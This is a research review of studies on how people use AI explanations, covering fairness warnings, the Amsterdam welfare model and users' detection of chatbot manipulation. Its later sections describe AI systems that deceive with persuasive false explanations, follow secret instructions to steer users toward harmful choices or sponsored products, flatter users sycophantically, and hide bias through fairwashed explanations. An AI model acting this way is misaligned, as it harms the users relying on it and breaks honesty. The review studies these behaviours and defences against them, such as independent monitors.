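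In their comments, participants without explanations judged universities by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some adopted the model's assessment, and one wrote of a women's college applicant that she "didn't go to a good college". Even after the warning, another participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

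Explanations made participants' decisions more accurate. This happened because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records in a way that made women more likely to repay late, so agreeing with the bias often led to the right answer. A company that tested the dashboard only for accuracy would have wrongly counted it as a success.

The results for warnings are less certain than those for explanations. Every participant received some kind of warning between the rounds, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. Participants had also just answered questions about fairness, which may have prompted some of them to approve more women. The comparison between explanations and no explanations comes from the first round, before the warnings and the fairness questions.

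The best result in the table is that people made fairer decisions after a warning about universities. This was also partly a recovery, because the explanation had made their decisions less fair. People who received both the explanation and the warning were no fairer than people who received neither.

### Overrides that move the mistakes around

People who suspect bias may overrule a model more often without getting better at finding its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked participants to decide from short biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI made stereotyped mistakes, tending to label female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors.

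Participants saw either no explanation or highlights of the words that mattered most. The highlights marked gendered words in one version and job-relevant words in the other. The researchers had trained two models to produce these highlights, but both gave exactly the same recommendations, so any difference between the groups could come only from the highlights.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than when they saw relevant ones. Their overrides tended to counter the stereotype, for example by changing a woman's label from teacher to professor. But they did this whether the AI's label was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

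Changing an AI's labels can make its results look fairer even when the person changing them cannot spot the errors. Suppose an AI labels 20 women as teachers, but 10 of them are professors. A participant who cannot tell which labels are wrong changes four of them to "professor", and two of those four women are in fact professors. There are still 10 mistakes, but now eight professors are labelled as teachers and two teachers are labelled as professors. The mistakes are less one-sided, although the participant is no better at recognising a professor.

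This may still be worthwhile if the main harm is that the mistakes all fall on the same people. Highlighting relevant words had the opposite effect. It made the AI look reasonable, and people followed its stereotyped labels more often, which widened the gap in error rates between men and women. Since the recommendations were identical, the highlighted words were a poor guide to how fair the recommendations were.

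### Flaws that nobody has pointed out

In most of these experiments, people could recognise race, gender or a university on the screen once they thought to look. A model may also depend on something that nobody suspects, such as the snow that gave away the wolves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained image models to rely on misleading cues and checked whether explanations revealed them. They tested three kinds of explanation:

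- feature attribution, which highlights parts of the image;
- concept activation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that a person has named, such as stripes;
- training point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

None of these explanations reliably exposed a cue that the user did not already know about. They did worst on cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. A heatmap can highlight the background, but a person looking at it would probably think about the objects there, not how sharp they were.

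Feature attribution also raised false alarms by suggesting that a model relied on a misleading cue when it did not. An auditor could therefore reject a sound model as well as approve a flawed one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of scoring explanations and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective for finding unknown cues.

Experts can miss a flaw even when the explanation points to it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

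The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when they used an ordinary AI model with explanations, but systematically biased models made their diagnoses considerably worse. The explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features of the X-rays, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

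Low bone density is a sign of old age, not of pneumonia. To use the highlight, a clinician would have to notice that it covered bone, realise that the model was using bone as a proxy for age, and then disregard the prediction. A clinician who was told "this model over-diagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80" would not need to work this out, but somebody would first have to discover the problem by comparing age groups.

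### Telling people how biased the model is

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct approach, putting a measure of the model's bias next to each recommendation. Forty-eight people, equally split between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, decided whether to grant parole to offenders. They worked without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, which ethnic group it disadvantaged, and how much each feature contributed to the bias.

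The chart's figures were randomly generated. The AI's recommendations were also artificial, and the researchers balanced them to be right equally often for each group. Participants had no real bias to detect, so the study tests how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether an explanation helps them find it.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the differences between Black and white offenders, and between men and women, in accuracy, the share denied parole and three kinds of error rate. Seven of these ten measures of unfairness were significantly lower with the chart than without AI. The chart did not make people less accurate overall, and they agreed with the AI about as often (56.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% without the chart).

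This is the most favourable result for any display of bias, but the study's design could have produced it. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with AI, and 32 with the chart. With 8 decisions, each person judged only four Black and four white offenders, so one extra mistake about either group changed the difference by 25 percentage points. With 32 decisions, one mistake changed it by about 6 points. The researchers averaged the size of each person's difference and ignored its direction, so random mistakes did not cancel out.

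The last row of the table shows the average difference that chance alone would produce if people had no bias and were right 60% of the time, which is close to their actual accuracy.

| Difference in accuracy (points) | No AI, 8 decisions | AI, 16 decisions | AI and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

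The observed differences were no larger than chance would produce, and they fell at about the same rate. The difference between the sexes fell as much as the difference between races, although the chart covered only ethnicity. Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. A new experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

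The chart also seemed to make decisions to deny parole more accurate. On average, 62.8% of these decisions were correct with the chart, 53.5% with recommendations alone and 45.3% without AI. The 45.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Half of the offenders later reoffended, and people judged about 60% of cases correctly without AI, so more than half of their denials must have been correct.

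Participants understood the chart moderately well, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time. Many people would therefore have misread which group they needed to protect, whatever the chart's effect on fairness. Participants also found the tool harder to use with the chart, and its average usability score fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

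### Deciding whether a difference is unfair

Even people who understand a table of group results may disagree about whether it shows bias. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, most of whom had some technical background, to rate the fairness of systems that predict cancer in two racial groups. In one example, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated three possible systems for everyone:

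- 88% accuracy for both groups;
- 83% for both groups;
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models differed like this, participants on average rated the unequal system fairest, even though the first system would have been better for Race B and no worse for Race A. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, they preferred equal results. Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a difference when they think it has a legitimate cause, such as cancer being harder to detect in one group.

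Participants were also less willing to accept higher accuracy for a group if the system had more training data about that group. A dashboard that shows only the two groups' accuracy figures therefore leaves out information people use to judge fairness. These findings may not apply to the general public, because the researchers recruited mainly through a university and data science groups, and kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey.

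### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows what bias tests can and cannot do in practice. The city wanted its system, Smart Check, to flag applications that needed investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag could cause distress. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the newsroom examined the code and had the city run further tests on data that the city could not legally share.

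Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to be understandable. It had 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnicity, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies for them. The designers could see the features, but to find out whether the model treated groups fairly, they had to compare its results for different groups.

The comparison gave different answers depending on the measure, as the figures for the first version show:

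| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. A dashboard with a single "fairness score" could support either conclusion, depending on which measure it used.

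The city chose the second measure, which spreads wrongful investigations evenly between the groups. But equalizing one measure can leave another unequal. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, but flagged 35% of Dutch applicants and 50% of non-Dutch applicants in total. Then 43% of the flags against Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 30% of those against non-Dutch applicants.

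On the city's chosen measure, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city found this before the model affected anyone's application. It adjusted how much weight each past case carried in training, and the difference almost disappeared. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city presented equal treatment as an advantage of the pilot and cited its bias analysis.

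From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all new applications. Its bias had reversed. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also led to more investigations, but these were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city shelved the project that November.

Its tests had revealed the original bias, and they revealed the reversal once the pilot was under way, but they did not show beforehand that the correction would fail on new applicants. Lighthouse Reports attributes some of the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, compared with about 7% of people whom staff flagged in practice. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversal.

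The correction for nationality also had an unintended effect on full-time parents. They were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened the difference.

To count wrongful flags, the city had to know which applications really needed investigation. It relied on its own staff's judgements, which it admitted were partly subjective. If staff had been unfairly suspicious of one group, the tests would have counted some of the model's unfair flags as correct.

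## Do explanations help people notice manipulation?

A chatbot can manipulate its users by flattering them, promoting a sponsor's product or arguing for something false. The organisation running an AI system can also mislead people by choosing explanations that make the system look better than it is. In experiments, most people did not notice either kind of manipulation without help. Warnings have had mixed results, and the most successful ones flagged specific messages during the conversation.

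### Explanations that argue for a falsehood

Sometimes the explanation itself deceives people. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,192 people in the US. Each person rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements seemed, saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

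Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also made people more likely to believe false headlines and doubt true ones than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor a person's level of trust in AI reliably protected against these effects.

Bad logic did make the explanations less convincing. For example, one explanation described a headline about the TV channel Newsmax's expansion plans as true because the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Even if both claims were correct, they would not show that the channel planned to expand, and a careful reader could notice this without looking anything up. But when an argument is valid and its facts are invented, the reader has to check the facts to find the problem.

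The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept only those that passed their checks, so the results apply to well-made deception. They also seem to have mislabeled one statement. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and gives the explanation that it is bright orange as an example of deception, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used this item as printed, participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right. This error does not affect the results for headlines, which came from a separate group of participants.

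### Assistants with a hidden goal

In Danry's experiment, people could at least see which beliefs the AI was promoting. An assistant with a hidden goal can be harder to catch, because its advice looks like ordinary help. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss made-up decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version was meant to help. Another had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

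Some participants made decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy. One tracker met the buyer's needs and budget. The others were a pre-order product with few or no reviews, an expensive model with unnecessary features, and a cheap one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Everyone rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

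| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (money) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (money) | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

For decisions about money, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the difference is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective, although it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. At least three-quarters of the people who used a manipulative assistant still called it helpful.

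The researchers did not ask whether people suspected a hidden motive, so the last two columns count only people who mentioned one unprompted. People may also be more careful with their own money than with an imaginary buyer's.

### Advertising inside the answer

Selling things is an obvious reason for companies to give a chatbot a hidden goal. Werner, Soraperra and Calvano (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, found that a chatbot could shift people's choices of product without their noticing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with five leading language models. They asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

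| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

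People who noticed some bias named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were really sponsored. Most people noticed no bias, which gave them a score of zero. With the chatbot that promoted books without a label, only 22.3% reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

The score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for people who could see labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have thought of sponsorship as bias. If so, the score understates how many people knew that the chatbot was promoting something.

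The labels and warning did not significantly reduce the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, but judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than the search engine.

The chatbot sold fewer sponsored books when it had to hide its sales pitch, but still about twice as many as would be expected from random choice.

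People often overlook labels. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested personalised adverts in a chatbot's answers, with a disclosure modelled on Google's label for sponsored search results. Of the people who could have seen the disclosure, 27 noticed it, 4 clicked on it for more information, and 29 did neither. Some people objected to the adverts themselves, and one asked the chatbot to remove the part about Nike.

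### Flattery

Flattery is harder to notice than an advert because there is no product to reveal it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's comments about a flattering chatbot and a non-flattering one. People described the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of comments and the other in 8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

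People may prefer a less accurate chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an ordinary chatbot against versions instructed to flatter users or to put accuracy first. Under pressure in a simulated conversation, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet users trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, and rated the flattering versions about the same as the ordinary one. A company that relied on user ratings would have no reason to choose the accurate chatbot.

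Some people do notice manipulation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who watched for words of praise, tried other AI systems or changed the chatbot's instructions to get franker answers. Their experiences show that users can detect sycophancy, but not how many others never noticed it. The chatbot's own explanations may not help those others, since a model can follow a user's opinion without mentioning that influence in its explanation.

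### Trials of warnings

The simplest remedy is a permanent banner above the chat. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested banners with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw no banner, and others saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI. Two stronger versions warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one added that this could harm relationships and well-being.

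The plain AI banner made no detectable difference. The stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. But they did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed perceptions without reducing the chatbot's influence, but the measured effects were similar in size. Both stronger banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 of the typical spread of people's answers. On the same scale, they lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and their data on that belief could not rule out effects of 0.19 and 0.20. The banners seem to have had little influence on people's judgement, and perhaps none.

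Theory also suggests that knowing about a chatbot's flattery does not fully protect users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated perfectly rational users talking to a flattering chatbot. Those who knew it might flatter them were much less likely to become convinced of something false, but some still did.

A warning could instead appear when a chatbot tries to steer the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative message. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that made ten scripted attempts to steer them. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative.

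| Help that people received | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a practice exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning that they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable live warning significantly reduced acceptance, and nothing significantly increased flagging. In every group, at least half of the people flagged no manipulative messages. People who saw the warnings reported no more awareness of manipulation afterwards. They may have become more cautious without being able to identify what was wrong.

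Accepting the chatbot's suggestion was not always a mistake. In the flattery test, for example, the chatbot complimented the user and then made a suggestion that might have been good. A choice between two hotels gives clearer evidence, because the chatbot favoured the one that cost more and had worse reviews. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissable warning, although each group had only 30 people.

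The largest effect comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that marked manipulative wording, named the tactic and showed the goal it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal, and they rated its advice as more biased. In an earlier trial with 12 people, one participant said they had felt the chatbot pushing them without knowing how, and that the labels made this clearer.

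This interface gave people much more specific information than a banner, which may be why it worked better. But the trials also tested different kinds of influence, and people may find it easier to reject a stranger's hidden goal than the idea that they behaved well in an argument.

People who faced a manipulative chatbot in these trials could protect themselves by distrusting everything it wrote. A fair test would therefore also give the warning to people using an honest assistant. This is important because some warnings were false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of the dog's alerts came at points where the script contained no manipulation, and human coders found manipulation in only about 2% of the messages at those points.

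None of these trials tested a readout of the chatbot's internal state, so it is still unknown whether a display like TalkTuner would help people notice when a chatbot is steering them.

### When the explanation hides the problem

An organisation that controls its own explanations can use them for fairwashing, or making an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term and showed that an organisation could do this for a whole model and for single decisions.

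An explanation can manipulate people without stating anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. A refused applicant might have got the loan if they had belonged to that group or earned twice as much. If the bank mentions only the income, the applicant will not learn that they have grounds for a complaint. People who control a model can also deliberately make explanation methods produce misleading results, so using a well-known method does not guarantee a trustworthy explanation.

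*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested whether selective explanations could make people accept a model they would otherwise reject. The researchers built a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The model used race and gender, which law students had said it should not use. It ignored previous jail time and failures to appear in court, which the students thought most relevant.

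Forty-one law students then saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with jail and court record, but not race or gender | 88% |

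All three explanations matched the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases, so a high match did not show that an explanation gave the model's real reasons. The students knew that the explanations showed only correlations, but most still trusted the model when race and gender were missing from the explanation.

Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be explained by chance. The study measured willingness to use the model, not bail decisions. Accurate but irrelevant detail had a milder effect in the bar exam experiment, where nobody had tried to tailor the detail to what participants wanted to see.

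### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Advertising notices are a familiar example of a company explaining its own system. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice in 2014. Users can open the notice from an advert to learn why Facebook showed them that advert.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, tested these notices by running their own adverts. They had chosen the targeting themselves, so they knew what a full explanation should contain. Privacy International, in a summary under the same title, describes the notices as often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

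*Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) criticized Facebook's ad notices for giving only the two most innocuous reasons, usually location and age. Suppose an advertiser paid to reach people in their thirties in Leeds whom Facebook believed to have low incomes. A notice that mentioned only age and city would be true but leave out the reason users would be most likely to object to.

In 2023 the company, now called Meta, added a section to the notice listing which of the user's past activities had influenced the choice of advert. Meta produces this list with machine-learning models similar to those that help select the adverts. The update gives users more information, but Meta still decides what they see. *Why am I Still Seeing This* sets a stricter standard, under which a fully transparent notice would include every choice by the advertiser that led to the user seeing the advert.

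### Why omissions are so hard to detect

If a bank lets applicants try out changes, they can test the reasons shown on the screen. To test a missing reason, they would have to guess what it was, and a list of true reasons looks the same whether or not it is complete.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns someone away because of their race can tell them it was because of their shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote service cannot rule out this kind of lie.

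A dashboard for a chatbot's internal state would have the same weakness if the chatbot's owner designed it. The car dealership in Zittrain's example could show buyers the assistant's guesses about their age and gender but leave out its estimate of how much they would pay. Buyers might trust the assistant more because the dashboard seemed open.

### What outside access would add

Letting people question the model is one way to limit the provider's control, because they can ask about a factor such as race without depending on someone else to mention it. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a tool for exploring different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, though six people are too few for a reliable percentage.

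Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue for monitors that are independent of the chatbot's provider and its commercial interests. Their dog monitor uses an open-weight model, and a future version might run on the user's computer, which would avoid sending private conversations to another company. However, an outside monitor that reads only the conversation may detect an overenthusiastic description of a hotel but not whether the hotel paid for it.

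Salvi and colleagues point out that a chatbot is difficult to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. With access, an auditor could check the instructions to see whether the company had told the chatbot to promote certain products, and the logs to see what it then did.

An auditor who examines only the explanations could still miss fairwashing. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that a fairwashed explanation can also fit new cases, so testing it on more people may not expose the deception. They propose looking at all the explanations that closely match the model and measuring how much the model's apparent unfairness varies between them. If some make the model look fair and others make it look very unfair, the one the company chose to show is weak evidence.

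Independent testers can also see patterns that no single user can. Suppose 1,000 people buy a book through a chatbot and a fifth of the books are sponsored. Without steering, about 200 people should buy a sponsored book. At the rate Salvi and colleagues found for the chatbot that hid its sales pitch, 407 would. Each buyer sees only one plausible recommendation, but a tester with the sales records and the list of sponsors would see the difference.

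## Which designs do non-specialists understand and use well?

People can misread an explanation even when the provider is honest. In experiments, lay users usually grasp the main message of a simple chart, but many draw conclusions that the chart does not support. Chat windows and extra controls have mostly taken more time or effort to use without improving understanding. Prompts that make people think for themselves have worked better, although people tend to dislike them.

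### What people read correctly, and what they add

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 UK adults four kinds of explanation for predictions about a person's risk of disease. Nearly four-fifths of the participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were:

- a feature importance chart, which ranked the factors the model relied on overall;
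- a decision surface, which mapped how one person's result would change as two factors varied;
- a counterfactual, which gave the glucose level and body mass index (BMI) that would have changed the person's result to low risk;
- the whole model, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation with a table of its numbers.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left out, so the correct answer to the second was impossible to infer.

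| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The paper gives the 39% figure directly, and its regression results imply the approximate ones.

The feature importance chart shows how much the model relies on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk. About four in five participants still judged a statement about the direction of the effect true or false. They may have answered from what they already knew about health. That would often give the right answer, but it would also keep them from noticing if the model had learned something odd.

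The decision surface and the counterfactual led to a different mistake. Each includes only two factors, and many people assumed these were the most important. A refused applicant told "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" could likewise conclude that income mattered most, when the program had only searched for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. On the same estimates, participants chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell when it was correct. Some may have avoided the answer because it felt like giving up.

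Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence is mixed. The counterfactual supports this conclusion, since it was harder to understand than the two charts and misled fewer people. But the whole model was as hard to understand as the counterfactual and misled people about as often as the charts did. Each explanation also had its own statements, which may not have been equally difficult.

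Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion from the feature importance chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

All the explanations were faithful, because they came from inherently interpretable models. But people who saw the whole model scored no higher than 50% on statements about it, so the public cannot necessarily understand a model that experts can read. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits alongside it, though they did not test whether this helps. For example, the feature importance chart could include the line "This chart does not show whether a factor raises or lowers your risk."

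### Feeling that you understand

Psychologists call one source of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to write out how the devices worked. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. A clear chart could create the same illusion about an AI model, because people who understand the chart may feel that they understand the model.

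An experiment with counterfactuals shows how far this feeling can depart from what people know. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, gave 64 students half an hour to work out which inputs influenced a model's yes-or-no answer. The inputs had only letters for names, so knowledge of the world was no help. Everyone could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked, but the program worked differently in each of three groups:

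- the settings stayed fixed;
- the program changed the settings at random each time;
- users had sliders that made each input more or less likely to change, or excluded it altogether.

| Average score | Fixed | Random | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| "I understand how the application's algorithm works" (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
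| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The sliders made the task more frustrating without improving test scores. People often used them to simplify the task by excluding inputs, which they did in about a third of the settings, compared with 14% when the program chose the settings. People with no control felt they understood the algorithm best, but test scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

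Kölmel and colleagues see this as consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth. But the application with sliders was more complicated, so the people who used it may simply have been right to feel that they understood less of it.

These participants were all studying technical or engineering subjects, and most scored well whichever version they used. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of less than a point. Lay people might find the sliders even harder, but the study didn't include any.

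Earlier experiments had mixed results. In a 2019 experiment by Cheng and others, which Kölmel and colleagues cite, sliders improved people's understanding of a university admissions model, though people took longer. Interactive displays in such comparisons often reveal more about the model than static ones do. When Kölmel and colleagues gave every group access to equivalent information, the advantage disappeared. If extra information produced the earlier gains, a designer could provide it without sliders. For example, people in a 2023 loan experiment by Bove and others understood more when they saw several counterfactuals instead of one.

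User input may be more useful when people have a goal. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), people played a game in which they chose plants to feed an imaginary alien. Some received no explanations, some received counterfactual explanations from DiCE, and others received counterfactual explanations from a method built around the user's feedback. Players with the feedback-based method did better at the task and reported more satisfaction and trust.

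This result calls for caution because Suffian had helped develop the winning method, and the analysis covers only the 70 of 101 participants who completed the experiment. The counterfactuals also told players which choices would have worked better, so a player could improve by following the suggestions without understanding much about the model. Players did follow that method's suggestions more than DiCE's. That helps if the suggestions are good, but it doesn't show that players would recognise a bad one.

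### A chat window or a dashboard

A chatbot might guide people to the explanation they need if they struggle to find it themselves. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju tested this at Delft University of Technology in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). Each of the 306 participants assessed ten loan applications, first deciding on their own, then seeing the AI's advice and having the chance to change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

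One group saw the advice without any explanation. Another had a dashboard with five tabs, including SHAP bars, a counterfactual and a page for trying out changes. Two groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat window with buttons and menus. For one of these two groups, the chat also compared the explanations with the three factors the user had named as most important. The last group could type any question to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to choose and describe the explanations.

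The last two columns of the table cover cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Format | Minutes spent | Correct decisions | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with menus | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with menus and the user's own reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
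| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every format with explanations made people much more likely to abandon a right answer. The groups did not differ significantly in their share of correct decisions, and none reached the 70% that people would have scored by always following the AI. People who chatted with GPT-4 spent almost three times as long as those with no explanation and were the least likely to keep a right answer.

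The paper's detailed results do not support the claim in its abstract that chat produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The chats with menus did not differ significantly from the dashboard on either measure. Aishwarya (2023) had already reported this in a master's thesis, *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, but its 245 participants were apparently the same people as in four of the paper's five groups, so it isn't independent confirmation.

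On the trial's objective measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did worse than the other groups that received explanations. This measure compared the three factors people said had most influenced their own decision with the factors SHAP ranked highest for the model. A participant who knew that the model relied on credit history, but who personally cared more about income, would have scored badly. The measure therefore captures whether people relied on the same factors as the model, which is different from knowing how the model worked.

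He et al. added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so its participants may have differed from the others. They suggest that fluent conversation strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth, but they did not measure the illusion directly. It is clearer that the chat groups took longer, though part of the extra time came from the design, which required them to view at least two explanations for each application.

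### What satisfied users can and cannot tell a designer

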